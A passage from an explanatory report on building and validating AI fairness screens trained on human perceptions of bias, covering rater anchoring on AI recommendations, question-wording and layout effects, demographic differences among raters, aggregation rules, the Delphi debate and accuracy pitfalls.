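The participants knew which bias to look for, so the experiments don't show that people can find one that nobody has pointed out, which participants in the facial-expression study failed to do. Participants also judged identical ratings differently, so seeing more bias doesn't necessarily mean seeing it accurately. In the last experiment, however, they were more likely to correct ratings that they attributed to an algorithm, and the corrected ratings were less biased.

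Raters can also pick up a bias from software. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose three of five applicants for jobs ranging from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Two applicants were white men, two were equally qualified Black, Hispanic or Asian men, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Anyone who rejected the unqualified applicant therefore had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other.

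For high-status jobs, participants working without AI favored white applicants 49% of the time. The figure rose to 90% when a simulated AI system recommended only white applicants and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white applicants. When the system had a milder bias, modeled on the behavior of real systems, it recommended white applicants 74% of the time and participants favored them 75% of the time. Some participants followed the recommendations even though they considered them poor. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to make choices somewhat less stereotypical, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

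Wilson and colleagues measured participants' choices rather than their judgments of bias, so some participants may have noticed the pattern and gone along with it anyway. Other experiments suggest that people often don't notice such patterns. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, participants edited scores from a biased hiring system much as they would edit scores from a system that made random errors, and they didn't explicitly recognize that the errors were systematic. Asking raters whether software influenced them is unlikely to help. Participants in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reported that an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although both had changed their answers equally.

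If raters have already seen a system's recommendations when they label examples, the screen might learn the system's biases and then approve it. Raters should therefore give their judgments before they see any recommendation, including a flag from an earlier version of the screen.

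## How do wording and presentation change the labels?

Raters who look at the same facts can give different answers when the question changes. The most direct evidence comes from *Judging facts, judging norms* by Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023). They invented four rules that each prohibit three things: a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for forum comments. The dog code, for example, prohibits any dog that is large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking.

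For each rule, the researchers collected 2,000 pictures or comments and got judgments from two sets of 20 people per item. One set never saw the rule. They answered three descriptive questions, such as whether the dog was large, and the researchers counted a violation if a person said yes to any of them. The other set read the rule and answered a normative question, whether the dog broke it, then said which features justified their answer.

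The descriptive answers implied more violations than the direct verdicts under all four rules, although the two procedures should give the same result, since a dog breaks the rule exactly when it has one of the features. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Combining three answers doesn't explain the gap, because people who knew the rule were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features. A lack of context doesn't explain it either, because the gap remained when the researchers told a third set of people that the clothes were for an office or school, or that the meals should be wholesome.

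Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm someone. Calling a medium-sized dog "large" is a harmless mistake in a description, but under the dog code a tenant could lose their pet because of it.

When tested against people's verdicts on new items, models trained on the descriptive answers wrongly reported violations more often than models trained on verdicts did. Training on descriptive answers reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the data. A more powerful model wouldn't solve this, because it would only reproduce the descriptive answers more faithfully.

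### "Do the groups differ?" and "Is this unfair?"

An employer who asks raters whether two groups' salaries differ will get different training labels than one who asks whether they are unfair. Suppose the men in a department earn $52,000 on average and the women $48,000, and the men have worked there longer. Most raters would say that the salaries differ, but many might not call the gap unfair. The first employer's model would learn to flag such departments, while the second's might learn to pass them.

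The mismatch could be larger than in the experiment, and it could go in either direction. Under the dog code, the facts determine the verdict, but no rule makes every pay gap unfair. For the employer in the earlier example, who selects men and women equally but requires a degree only from the women, labelers would answer "no" to the descriptive question and probably "yes" to the normative one.

The normative question is not necessarily better for a screen, because raters may hesitate to call a company unfair when that sounds like an accusation. A screen trained on their answers would then miss cases that deserve a second look, even though a flag only starts a review. "Should someone look into this?" would fit the screen's purpose better than either question, but none of these experiments tried it.

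### An acceptable share that people would still trade

Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*, ran the experiment on sharing pirate treasure that supplied the human answers for the earlier comparison with language models. They asked some participants whether their share was acceptable and offered others a swap, counting a refusal as a judgment that the share was fair. They avoided asking directly whether a share was fair because people might understand the word differently.

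Han and colleagues report that offering a swap lowered the rate of "fair" verdicts from 73% to 31%. Hosseini and colleagues leave open whether the two measures capture different aspects of fairness or whether the measurement method changed how participants saw their shares.

Asking people whether their share is acceptable is arguably a different question from asking whether they would swap it. A pirate with $60 of treasure can find that acceptable and still prefer a bundle worth $90. Participants behaved similarly. In the version that hid other pirates' valuations, they made 190 of the 224 possible swaps that would give them a more valuable bundle. In simple models that Hosseini and colleagues trained to predict the answers, the size of a participant's own share was generally the best predictor of whether they found it acceptable, while the most they could gain from a swap was the best predictor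 of whether they kept it. When nobody else had a more attractive bundle, answers to the two questions did not differ significantly.

*Epistemic vs. Counterfactual Fairness in Allocation of Resources* (2022), an earlier study in the same line of research, describes a swap as a sign of perceived envy, which seems closer to what the offer measures. But the offer may also have drawn participants' attention to comparisons they would otherwise have ignored. Each participant answered only one kind of question, so the experiment can't show how many people would call a share acceptable and then trade it away.

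Builders can roughly test any pair of questions by asking whether a sensible person could answer them differently without contradicting themselves. If so, the builder has to choose the question that fits the screen's purpose. If not, any difference in the answers is an unwanted effect of wording. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) cites a standard example from survey research, in which people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television and whether it should "allow" them. The raters in the scatter-plot pilot may have been inconsistent in the same way, since they reported more differences when asked about difference than when asked about similarity.

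Even the layout of a form can change the labels. Kern and colleagues randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task in which they marked tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. The tweets and definitions were the same in every version. When both categories appeared on one screen, people marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech. When they checked all their tweets for hate speech before checking any for offensive language, they marked 33.5% as hate speech. Models trained on the five sets of labels made noticeably different predictions about new tweets.

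Some changes matter less. Balagopalan and colleagues found no significant difference on a subsample when they asked whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it violated the rule. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a small survey in which scores for two pairs of reworded but equivalent prompts shifted by an average of 17.7 points, but only one shift was statistically significant. Builders can't safely guess which changes will matter, so they have to test them.

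### Background figures and the name on the decision

Raters' judgments also depend on the information shown with a case. In the pirate scenario, people judged 58% of shares fair when they knew only their own valuations of the treasure, and 47% when they also learned the others' valuations.

Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, tested the effect of background figures on 85 people, most of whom knew something about machine learning. Participants rated the fairness of systems that detect cancer in patients of two races. In one example, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants then rated three systems trained on both races:

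| System | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Equal, at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Original gap kept | 88% | 78% |

Participants preferred systems that treated the races equally when the separate models were equally accurate or when they had no accuracy figures for those models. When they saw an accuracy gap of 10 percentage points between the separate models, they gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the gap. They rated it significantly above the system that gave both races the average accuracy. They also tended to rate it above the system that gave both races the higher accuracy, which would leave nobody worse off, although the evidence for this is weaker.

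Tong and colleagues think participants used the separate models' results as a reference point and took the gap as a sign that cancer is harder to detect in one race. When the race with the better results also had 3 or 20 times as much training data, the preference for keeping the gap was no longer statistically significant. Participants apparently recognized that a shortage of data, which a hospital could fix, might have caused the gap.

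One extra line of figures could therefore change a label used to train a screen. Raters who see only that a system is 88% accurate for one race and 78% for the other may call it unfair, while raters who also see that separate models did no better may not. The extra information doesn't guarantee a better judgment, because the separate models could have been trained on the same faulty data. The result also comes from a select group. Of the 380 people who began the survey, 186 didn't finish, and the researchers excluded many others for inconsistent, hasty or uniform answers.

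The supposed source of a decision matters too. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed 179 people assessments of ten loan applicants and told them whether each applicant had repaid. Some participants believed a credit analyst had made the assessments, while others believed a statistical model had. Everyone saw four applicants who repaid despite a prediction that they wouldn't. Two of these four were women in the unbiased version, and all four were women in the biased version.

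Participants rated the model about a third of a standard deviation less fair than the analyst, although both gave identical assessments. The gap appeared only after participants had seen a mistake. In the biased version, but not the unbiased one, the first mistake lowered the model's fairness rating significantly more than the analyst's. Two participants who saw the analyst wrongly turn down every creditworthy woman praised the analyst as fair.

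A screen trained on judgments of human decisions might therefore be too lenient on software, by the standards people apply to it. The size of this effect is uncertain. In the Airbnb experiment described earlier, people judged another person's ratings about as harshly as an algorithm's, perhaps because the researchers had warned them about the likely bias.

### Text or a scatter plot

Charts can change judgments even when the data behind them stay the same. *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors* (van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues, 2021) asked 80 people which facts an algorithm should use to predict whether someone will repay a loan or commit another crime. Half saw the data for each fact as a scatter plot, and half read a short summary that divided the data into three bands. The researchers analyzed the answers of the 75 who showed a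 basic understanding of the task.

Overall, people who read the text were more willing to let the algorithm use a fact, but they were less willing when the fact was demographic, such as age. In the researchers' statistical model of the loan questions, switching from a scatter plot to text multiplied the odds of approval by about 2.2 for facts specific to lending, such as the size of the loan, and by about 0.44 for demographic facts. The researchers suspect that the plots made differences between groups easier to see, but that wouldn't explain why the plots made demographic facts more acceptable. The text summary also left out detail, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reading text from that of having less information.

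Nearly everyone rejected deliberately irrelevant facts, such as a defendant's height, so participants were paying attention. But those who saw separate scatter plots for people who repaid and people who didn't were less confident in their answers, and some said they couldn't read the graphs.

### Why more raters don't help

Suppose 58% of people would call a set of loan decisions fair if they thought an analyst had made them. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift as large as the one Mok and colleagues measured would reduce this to about 45% among people who thought a statistical model had made the same decisions. The majority label would change from "not biased" to "biased".

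The share of raters who answer "fair" is the sum of three parts:

observed share = s + b + e

Here s is the share of the population that would say "fair" under the first description (58%), b is the shift caused by changing the description (−13 percentage points), and e is the random error from asking a sample of people. The typical size of e is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of raters and p is the share of the population that would say "fair" under the description they see. With p near one half, the typical error is about 22 points for 5 raters, 5 points for 101 and 1.6 points for 1,001. The shift b doesn't depend on n, because every additional rater reads the same description, which shifts answers in the same direction on average.

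The table gives the probability that a majority of raters will say "fair":

| Number of raters | Credited to an analyst | Credited to a model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 41% |
| 101 | 95% | 16% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 0.1% |

With five raters per description, the two labels would differ about 53% of the time, mostly by chance, and with 1,001 raters they would differ almost every time. A larger panel therefore gives a more reliable answer to the question as worded, but it also makes the label depend more on the wording. The experiment on rules supports this, since its gap remained after averaging 20 people's answers for each item. Testing the screen on new cases wouldn't reveal the problem if the test labels came from the same wording.

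### Remedies and their limits

The easiest remedy is to record exactly what raters saw. Balagopalan and colleagues want developers to disclose the questions behind their labels, and to test any model that makes normative judgments against people's answers to a normative question. If the existing labels are descriptive, the researchers suggest fine-tuning the model on normative ones. This helps only if the developer knows which question to ask.

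When several wordings seem equally good, the builder can assign them to raters at random so that no wording is used mainly for one kind of case. If raters answered "do the groups differ?" about salaries and "is this unfair?" about hiring, a model might learn that salary data are more biased, even if the labels differed only because of the question. Random assignment also lets the builder measure how much the wording changes the labels.

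Mixing the descriptions doesn't produce a neutral label, however. In the loan example, an equal mix gives 51.5% "fair", and the builder would need about 4,300 raters to distinguish that from a tie with 95% confidence. If two-thirds of raters read the version about a statistical model, the figure falls to 49.3% and the label flips again. Averaging answers to separate questions makes even less sense. The average of the pirates' 73% and 31% is 52%, which measures neither acceptability nor envy.

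Another option is to give the model the wording as an input, so that it learns to predict the answer to a particular question about a particular case. The builder can then run each case under several wordings and send it for review if the predicted majority changes. The model has to learn how wording and case interact, because a fixed correction would fail if the effect reverses between kinds of case, as it did with the text and scatter plots.

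Learning these interactions takes a lot of data. Collecting 20 answers on each of 200 data slices means 4,000 answers, or 16,000 under four wordings. Even then, the model would be unreliable for a wording missing from its training data. Replacing the raters with a language model would reduce the cost, but language models' fairness judgments also change with the wording of the question.

The builder can also ask each rater several questions about the same case: whether the groups differ, whether there could be a good reason, whether the result is unfair, and whether someone should investigate. The answers would show which raters see no gap and which see one but accept it. But earlier questions can influence later answers, depending on what is asked. In a previous experiment that Kern and colleagues describe, raters marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3%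 when it came after a question about offensive language. Balagopalan and colleagues found that asking for the verdict before or after the facts made no significant difference.

Keeping only the cases on which all the questions lead to the same label would remove many of those that people find hardest to judge, leaving a screen few such examples to learn from. For school meals, descriptive and normative questions produced significantly different answers on 63% of the items that raters found contentious, compared with 38% of all items.

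## Whose sense of fairness does the model learn, and what authority does it have?

Raters disagree even when they answer the same question about the same case, and some of their disagreements follow age, education, politics or personal experience. A perception-trained screen therefore depends on who labeled its training data. Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Whose Preferences?*, using the pairs of online comments described earlier, in which two versions of a comment mention different demographic groups.

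The researchers kept the 1,500 pairs of comments on which earlier raters had disagreed most. A thousand people, half from Mechanical Turk and half from Prolific, both online marketplaces for paid tasks, judged 20 pairs each. For each pair, they could answer that it would be unfair for a moderator to delete only one of the comments, or choose one of three answers that accepted different treatment. They also guessed what the average American would answer. For a typical pair, two answers picked at random had a 56% chance of differing.

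Education, politics and age predicted people's own opinions. Raters whose education ended with high school had 0.79 times the odds of accepting different treatment, compared with raters with at least a bachelor's degree. For example, if 40% of the graduates accepted it for some pair, about 35% of the high-school group would. Political independents were less willing to accept it than Democrats, while Republicans and Democrats did not differ significantly. The direction of the age effect is unclear because the paper's regression results show raters aged 38 and over favoring equal treatment more than younger ones, but its discussion describes the reverse.

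Gender made no significant difference. Race and LGBTQ+ identity predicted only raters' guesses about the average American's view. LGBTQ+ raters were the most likely to think their own view differed from the average American's. Their own view matched their guess 73% of the time, compared with 90% for people over 67.

### Agreement on the ranking, disagreement on the cutoff

*Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues, 2022) asked 329 Americans to rate from 1 to 7 how fair it is for an algorithm like COMPAS to use each of eight facts about a defendant in bail decisions. Very conservative respondents gave average ratings about one point higher than very liberal ones. Age, education, gender and race had no consistent effect.

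The political gap was widest for juvenile records. Holding other characteristics fixed, the researchers' model predicts that a very liberal respondent would rate juvenile misdemeanors 3.4 and a very conservative one would rate them 5.0. The neutral point is 4, so the two would give opposite labels. Yet all the political groups ranked the eight facts in nearly the same order of fairness. They disagreed mostly about the cutoff between fair and unfair, and yes-or-no answers don't show how much they agree. A builder who collects ratings instead can train a screening model on the shared ranking and choose the cutoff openly.

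Ratings also differed by experience. About 48 of the respondents had attended a bail hearing, and they rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.8 points less fair than the others did. They may have learned something at the hearing, or people who attend one may already hold different views. Either way, a panel balanced by race and sex could easily include no one who has attended a hearing.

Some cases divide people more sharply. For *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues described a hiring or bail algorithm to 1,193 Americans. Some read that it treated all groups equally, some that it favored groups that have historically faced discrimination (an "affirmative" algorithm), and some that it favored historically privileged groups. Participants of all races and political views approved of equal treatment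 and disapproved of favoring the privileged.

Participants disagreed about the affirmative algorithm. In hiring, the more liberal participants were, the more they trusted and supported it. In bail decisions, politics made no significant difference, but non-white participants rated it fairer than white participants did. The descriptions didn't name the groups that would benefit, so participants may have had different groups in mind, and liberals did name more groups as marginalized. Telling some participants about past and continuing discrimination in hiring or bail had no significant effect on their opinions of the algorithms.

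A screen trained on such answers would learn much the same thing about favoritism toward the privileged whoever the raters were. But its assessment of a recruitment program for an underrepresented group would depend on which raters were chosen. Online panels don't automatically represent the public's political views. In the bail survey, 51% of respondents were liberals or Democrats, compared with 33% of the public, even though the researchers made a special effort to recruit conservatives.

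### What models learned from different groups

It seems natural to expect that a model trained on women's answers will predict women best. Lerner and colleagues found that this usually isn't so. They trained separate versions of BERT, the early language model that Dorner and colleagues had used, on the answers of each group. The table shows balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 50%:

| Answers to predict | Model trained on the same group | Model trained on the other group | Model trained on everyone |
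|---|---|---|---|
| Women's | 62.0% | 62.7% | 63.4% |
| Men's | 59.8% | 60.7% | 60.4% |
| Non-white raters' | 55.6% | 58.4% | 57.4% |
| White raters' | 66.5% | 58.1% | 64.5% |
| Under 38 | 60.5% | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| 38 and over | 59.1% | 62.9% | 66.0% |

In four of the six rows, the other group's model did better, although the differences for women and men are within the margin of error. Still, when the researchers tested all the models on everyone's answers, accuracy differed significantly with the gender, race or age of the raters who produced the training data.

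Some groups' answers seem easier to predict than others', whichever model is used. The researchers suggest that the amount of data and the disagreement within each group may contribute. In the bottom row, the older group's model did worse than the younger group's even though the older group had about five times as many raters, so a shortage of raters can't explain that result.

These models also all predict their raters' guesses about what the average American thinks, rather than the raters' own views. The contentious pairs alone were too hard to learn from, so Lerner and colleagues added thousands of older pairs, most of which came only with such guesses. A model trained on non-white raters' guesses about the average American is a poor substitute for a model of what non-white raters think, and the low scores in that row may partly reflect this. An employer who buys a screen "trained on a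 diverse panel" should ask whether the panel members gave their own views or guessed the average American's.

### How a majority label silences the people who notice

Suppose a hiring tool disadvantages a group that makes up 12% of the raters. Members of the group recognize the problem and flag the case 70% of the time, much as Black participants were quicker to object to the sad Black faces in the experiment described earlier. Everyone else flags it 20% of the time. The share of all raters who flag it is

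0.12 × 0.70 + 0.88 × 0.20 = 0.084 + 0.176 = 0.26.

Only 26% of raters object, so the case gets the label "not biased", and the model learns to pass similar cases. Even if every member of the group flagged the case, the total would still be under 30%. As with the effects of wording, adding raters would only make the wrong label more certain.

Recording the overall share instead of the majority label preserves more information, but it doesn't show how the groups differ. A salary formula that bothers 26% of people in each group would produce the same figure as the hiring tool. The majority can also object to something that helps the smaller group. If the employer starts a recruitment program for that group, and 5% of the group and 60% of everyone else call it biased, the overall share is 53% and the program is labeled "biased".

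The table shows how five rules would treat these three cases, with the expected share of objections in parentheses. In the last two rows, a 12-member jury decides each case, and the builder chooses how many seats go to the smaller group.

| The screen flags a case if | Harmful hiring tool | Salary formula | Recruitment program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most raters object | Pass (26%) | Pass (26%) | Flag (53%) |
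| A quarter of raters object | Flag (26%) | Flag (26%) | Flag (53%) |
| Most of either group object | Flag (70%) | Pass (26%) | Flag (60%) |
| Most of a jury object, with 6 seats for the smaller group | Pass (45%) | Pass (26%) | Pass (33%) |
| Most of a jury object, with 8 seats for the smaller group | Flag (53%) | Pass (26%) | Pass (23%) |

The raters' opinions are identical in every row. Whoever picks the rule decides whether anyone reviews the hiring tool.

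### What each alternative requires someone to decide

Keeping the full distribution of answers means training the model to predict what share of people would object. Someone then has to decide what share is enough to trigger a review. For the distribution to reveal the hiring tool's problem, the builder also has to record each rater's answers and relevant characteristics, and recruit enough people from small groups. With ten raters per case, a group that makes up 12% of the pool would be missing from 28% of the panels.

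Building a separate model for each group requires someone to define the groups. Lerner and colleagues had too few raters for fine distinctions, so they put everyone who wasn't white in one group, divided raters into those under 38 and those 38 or over, and left the 12 non-binary participants out of the analyses involving gender. Groups defined by several characteristics were even smaller. The data included only five non-white Republican women aged 38 or over, too few to represent others in that group.

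The group models then voted, with one vote each regardless of how many raters each had learned from. This ensemble predicted the majority view significantly better than a single model in 9 of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, and significantly worse in none. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 60.5% for non-white raters and from 63.0% to 68.4% for white raters, so the gap between them grew. Some of the improvement may have nothing to do with representation, because combining several models often makes predictions more accurate.

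Choosing a jury requires the most explicit decision about whose judgments count. Lerner and colleagues point to 2022 work by Gordon and colleagues that predicts individual raters' judgments and combines them, instead of predicting the majority label. With such a model, a builder can specify who sits on the jury, predict each juror's answer and report the result. IndieLabel, the auditing tool described earlier, also relies on predicting one person's ratings.

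The builder has to state how many jury seats each group gets, and anyone can question that choice. A jury for a hiring tool might give extra seats to people with disabilities if the tool scores video interviews, or to older workers if it screens for recent graduates. But an employer could try several juries and keep the one that approves its system, so the employer should set the number of seats for each group before seeing any results.

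Jurors chosen by demographic group may not share their group's typical opinion, if there is one. They also never see the case, because a model predicts their answers. When the model predicts a group's answers with 56% accuracy, adding jurors from that group mostly adds noise.

### The Delphi dispute

All these rules assume that people's opinions, properly combined, are a suitable standard for judging a system. Researchers have argued about a similar assumption since 2021, when the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi, a model that predicts moral judgments.

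Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained Delphi on 1.7 million crowd-worker judgments of everyday situations. Delphi responds to "helping a friend" with "It's good" and to "helping a friend spread fake news" with "It's bad". On new examples, it matched the crowd's labels 92.8% of the time. The researchers called the project descriptive, meaning that it records what people believe without prescribing what they should believe.

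Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) replied in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that a system that outputs moral verdicts can't remain descriptive. "It's wrong" tells the user how to act, whereas "Most people we asked think this is wrong" only describes the people asked. If those people disagree 60–40, a survey can report the split, but a system that gives a verdict has to choose one side.

*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), the published version of their critique, has a section called "The Tyranny of the Mean". A crowd's average guess of an ox's weight can be very accurate, and anyone can check it by weighing the ox. Nobody can check the average moral opinion that way, and it may be plainly unjust. In parts of Europe, most people hold prejudices against Roma, and a model trained on their judgments could learn those prejudices.

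Talat and colleagues also object that nobody is accountable for the model's verdict. Each crowd worker could defend their own judgments, but the model combines those judgments into new ones that no worker made or knows about. People affected by the verdict have nobody to argue with, and the researchers think societies need argument to correct their moral mistakes.

In a later revision of their paper, Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their moral views since 1981. The survey's researchers report the most common answers without endorsing them. The comparison is a fair defense of Jiang and colleagues' intentions, but it doesn't fit Delphi's output. Readers of the survey can see which country an answer comes from, whereas a Delphi answer such as "It's wrong" doesn't show that the judgments behind it came mainly from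 educated white Americans.

The 2025 journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues), relies more on the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951, Rawls proposed looking for moral principles in the patterns of many people's judgments. He later argued that principles and judgments must correct each other, so principles of justice can also overrule widespread beliefs. Jiang and colleagues agree, and accept that a model trained only on crowd judgments will pick up the crowd's shared prejudices.

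Delphi's developers tested it for prejudice by combining 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall and with 6.1% of those about socioeconomic groups such as homeless people. Changing "have" to "should have" lowered the overall rate to 0.2%, another case in which descriptive and normative wordings produced different answers. Additional training on judgments about topics such as race and gender lowered the original rate from 1.3% to 0.7%.

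This test departs from the descriptive aim. If most crowd workers believed that homeless people lack some right, a perfectly accurate model of their beliefs would fail the test. Jiang and colleagues count such answers as errors, so they judge public opinion by an outside standard, which is much of what Talat and colleagues had asked for. They also built a version that combines Delphi's predictions with ten fixed moral principles, such as a rule against killing. This version did 3.7% better than the original on morally charged trick questions and 2.0% worse on ordinary ones.

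The two sides still disagree about whether such models are worth building. Jiang and colleagues see Delphi as a foundation for better systems, though they say it is "not ready to serve as an authoritative guide" to everyday ethics. Talat and colleagues call the approach unsafe at any level of accuracy. They would rather build protections into technology, as carmakers did with seat belts, which work without any understanding of ethics.

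The dispute applies directly to a fairness screen, where both the output and its use can turn a description of opinion into a verdict. "About 26% of people like our raters would object to this" is a description that someone can check, while "not biased" is a verdict. An employer who releases a hiring tool because the screen output "not biased" has treated a prediction about opinion as permission, whatever the screen's builders intended.

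### Where public perception has authority

One argument for using people's perceptions of fairness is that somebody has to choose a standard, and the choice is more legitimate if the people who live with the results take part. Ahnert, Smirnov and colleagues (2021) make this case in *The Fair Ceptron* for their software, which collects people's fairness ratings and compares them with fairness metrics. They add that involving those affected could make people more willing to accept the outcome. In their demonstration, 136 volunteers rated imaginary university admissions, and the ratings varied with the volunteers' gender and politics.

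This argument is strongest when the raters are the applicants, patients or defendants whom the system will judge. It is much weaker for anonymous crowd workers, who have no stake in the result. Even affected raters have less say than they might think, because a questionnaire gives them no chance to hear objections or change the rule. Talat and colleagues call a moral standard derived this way "populism without democracy".

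People may also know things that the data leave out. Someone who has sat through a bail hearing may understand what a juvenile record does and doesn't reveal about a defendant, and a wheelchair user may see why a test of typing speed at a standard desk is unfair. Such knowledge is a good reason to ask people, but usually only a few of them have it, so a majority vote tends to discard it. Raters have no special knowledge to contribute on questions that need figures for whole groups, such as whether medical costs understate Black patients' needs.

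Those who defend relying on people's perceptions of fairness can also point out that formulas involve human choices, such as the 0.8 threshold for the impact ratio. This answers the complaint that perception is subjective while metrics are neutral, but it doesn't show that the crowd chooses better. A formula is also easier to challenge because anyone can read it. A rejected applicant can argue that 0.8 is too lenient, but has no stated rule to dispute if the decision came from a model trained on thousands of opinions.

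The main argument against relying on perception is that prejudice can be popular. Suppose an employer rejects Roma applicants in a town where 70% of people see nothing wrong with that. A screen trained on the townspeople's majority label would learn to pass the employer's decisions, and a more accurate model would pass them more reliably. Anti-discrimination law protects these applicants whether or not their neighbors object, and it would do little for them if it depended on majority approval. Opinions also change. Talat and colleagues mention slavery and homophobia, which many people once defended, and a screen keeps applying the opinions its raters held when they answered.

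The argument is much weaker when a company is choosing among several lawful and defensible options. If the company can't decide whether applicants' commuting distance is an acceptable criterion, and the criterion doesn't disadvantage a protected group, the company has little reason to trust its engineers' intuition over the views of employees and applicants. Perception also matters when the harm is the offense itself, as with a demeaning job advertisement. In that case, the people it demeans are better judges than the average reader.

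An employer can guard against popular prejudice by letting people's objections add cases to the review queue but never remove cases from it. If a fairness metric had flagged the Roma applicants' case, it would then stay in the queue even if few of the townspeople objected. But reviewers' time is limited, so if most raters dislike recruitment programs for minorities, those programs will keep being sent for review and may crowd out more important cases. Someone at the company has to set the priorities and be prepared to defend them to the people affected.

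## How should a screen be validated before use?

Agreement with its raters shows that a model has learned to reproduce their judgments. A model that perfectly imitated the participants in the facial-expression study would miss the same biases they did. An employer also needs to know how many biased cases the screen finds, and only evidence from outside the panel of raters can show that.

Before anyone relies on a screen, its builder has to define what it should detect and find independent answers to check it against. The builder also has to test it on unfamiliar domains, wordings and groups, count its errors by type, and compare it with cheaper methods. The last step is a trial run in which the screen's results are not used in decisions.

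### Answers that don't come from the raters

What counts as an error depends on whether the screen predicts perceived unfairness, a statistical disparity or wrongful treatment. The right check for perceived unfairness is a new panel's answers. For the other two, the builder needs a reference standard, meaning independent evidence of which cases are biased.

The easiest test to make uses planted bias. The builder takes a real salary table, shuffles the labels "man" and "woman" among comparable employees to break any link between sex and pay, and then lowers women's salaries by a known amount in chosen parts of the table. The same method can plant subtler faults, such as splitting the women's salaries into two clusters or deleting most of one group's records. Planted faults tend to be neater than real ones. People also plant only the biases they have thought of, so someone other than the builder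 should choose which to plant.

A screen can be tested on cases that have already been audited. Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch agency that pays student grants used a simple algorithm to help decide whose grants to check, and it contributed to indirect discrimination. In 2023, the organization Algorithm Audit examined the algorithm using aggregate figures from the national statistics office on students' countries of birth and origin. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) then used that audit to check a tool that looks for unfairly treated clusters of people without demographic labels. The tool's most disadvantaged cluster contained more vocational students, more students living close to their parents, and more people aged 15–18 or 25–50. The researchers compared such clusters with the groups that the first audit had found to be disadvantaged. They call this a validation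 of the tool, not a replacement for an audit that uses demographic data. A perception-trained screen could be checked the same way, although an audit that finds no bias doesn't prove that there was none.

Measured outcomes are the remaining source of evidence for testing a screen. In the study of the medical algorithm, the bias was visible in the illness records but not in the cost records, so a screen given only cost data could be tested against the illness records.

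The reference standard must also be independent of the training labels. Tupakula and Shamsuddin claim that their raters' impressions "reliably correlate with known bias cases", but they identify those cases with the same t-tests that help decide the training labels. A model scored against those cases would get credit for learning the rule used to label its training data.

### What 89% accuracy hides

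Imagine a company with 1,000 data slices, of which 50 are biased, and a screen with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%:

| | Biased | Not biased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 95 | 130 |
| Passed | 15 | 855 | 870 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is a poor measure here because most slices are unbiased, so it mostly reflects how a program treats those. The screen gets 35 + 855 = 890 slices right, which makes it 89% accurate. A program that never flags anything gets 950 right and is 95% accurate. The screen is still more useful, because 35 of its 130 flags (about 27%) are correct, whereas 130 slices chosen at random would include only six or seven biased ones.

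The builder should report the four counts in the table and the share of biased slices in the test. A vendor who tested this screen on 500 biased and 500 unbiased slices could truthfully advertise that 350 of its 400 flags, or seven in eight, were correct, even though only about one in four would be correct when the company used it.

An overall sensitivity of 70% can also be an average of very different rates. If 30 of the 50 biased slices have an obvious gap in average pay and 20 involve a misleading proxy, the screen might find all 30 pay gaps but only five of the proxies. It might also find most gaps that harm women but few that harm older workers. The builder therefore has to report errors separately for each kind of bias and each affected group, which takes many test cases.

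The number of biased cases needed to estimate a sensitivity p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

Estimating a sensitivity of 70% with a margin of 10 percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.01, or about 81, biased slices. Halving the margin to 5 points takes about 323. If 5% of real slices are biased, an auditor would have to investigate around 1,620 randomly chosen slices to find 81 biased ones, which is the main practical reason for planting them. Estimating sensitivity separately for each combination of four kinds of bias and three affected groups takes 12 × 81, or 972, cases. The formula assumes that the cases are independent. Overlapping slices, such as "women in sales" and "women over 50", contain some of the same people, so they provide less information than the same number of independent slices.

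### New domains and new charts

A screen meant for general use should be tested on a domain that was not in its training data. If its builder has judgments about salaries, hiring and loans, the model should be trained on two of these domains and tested on the third. Builders often test a model on examples chosen at random from the data they collected, which closely resemble the training examples, and such a test can miss failures in new domains. The model that identified biased language in childbirth notes, for example, did much worse on notes from other specialties.

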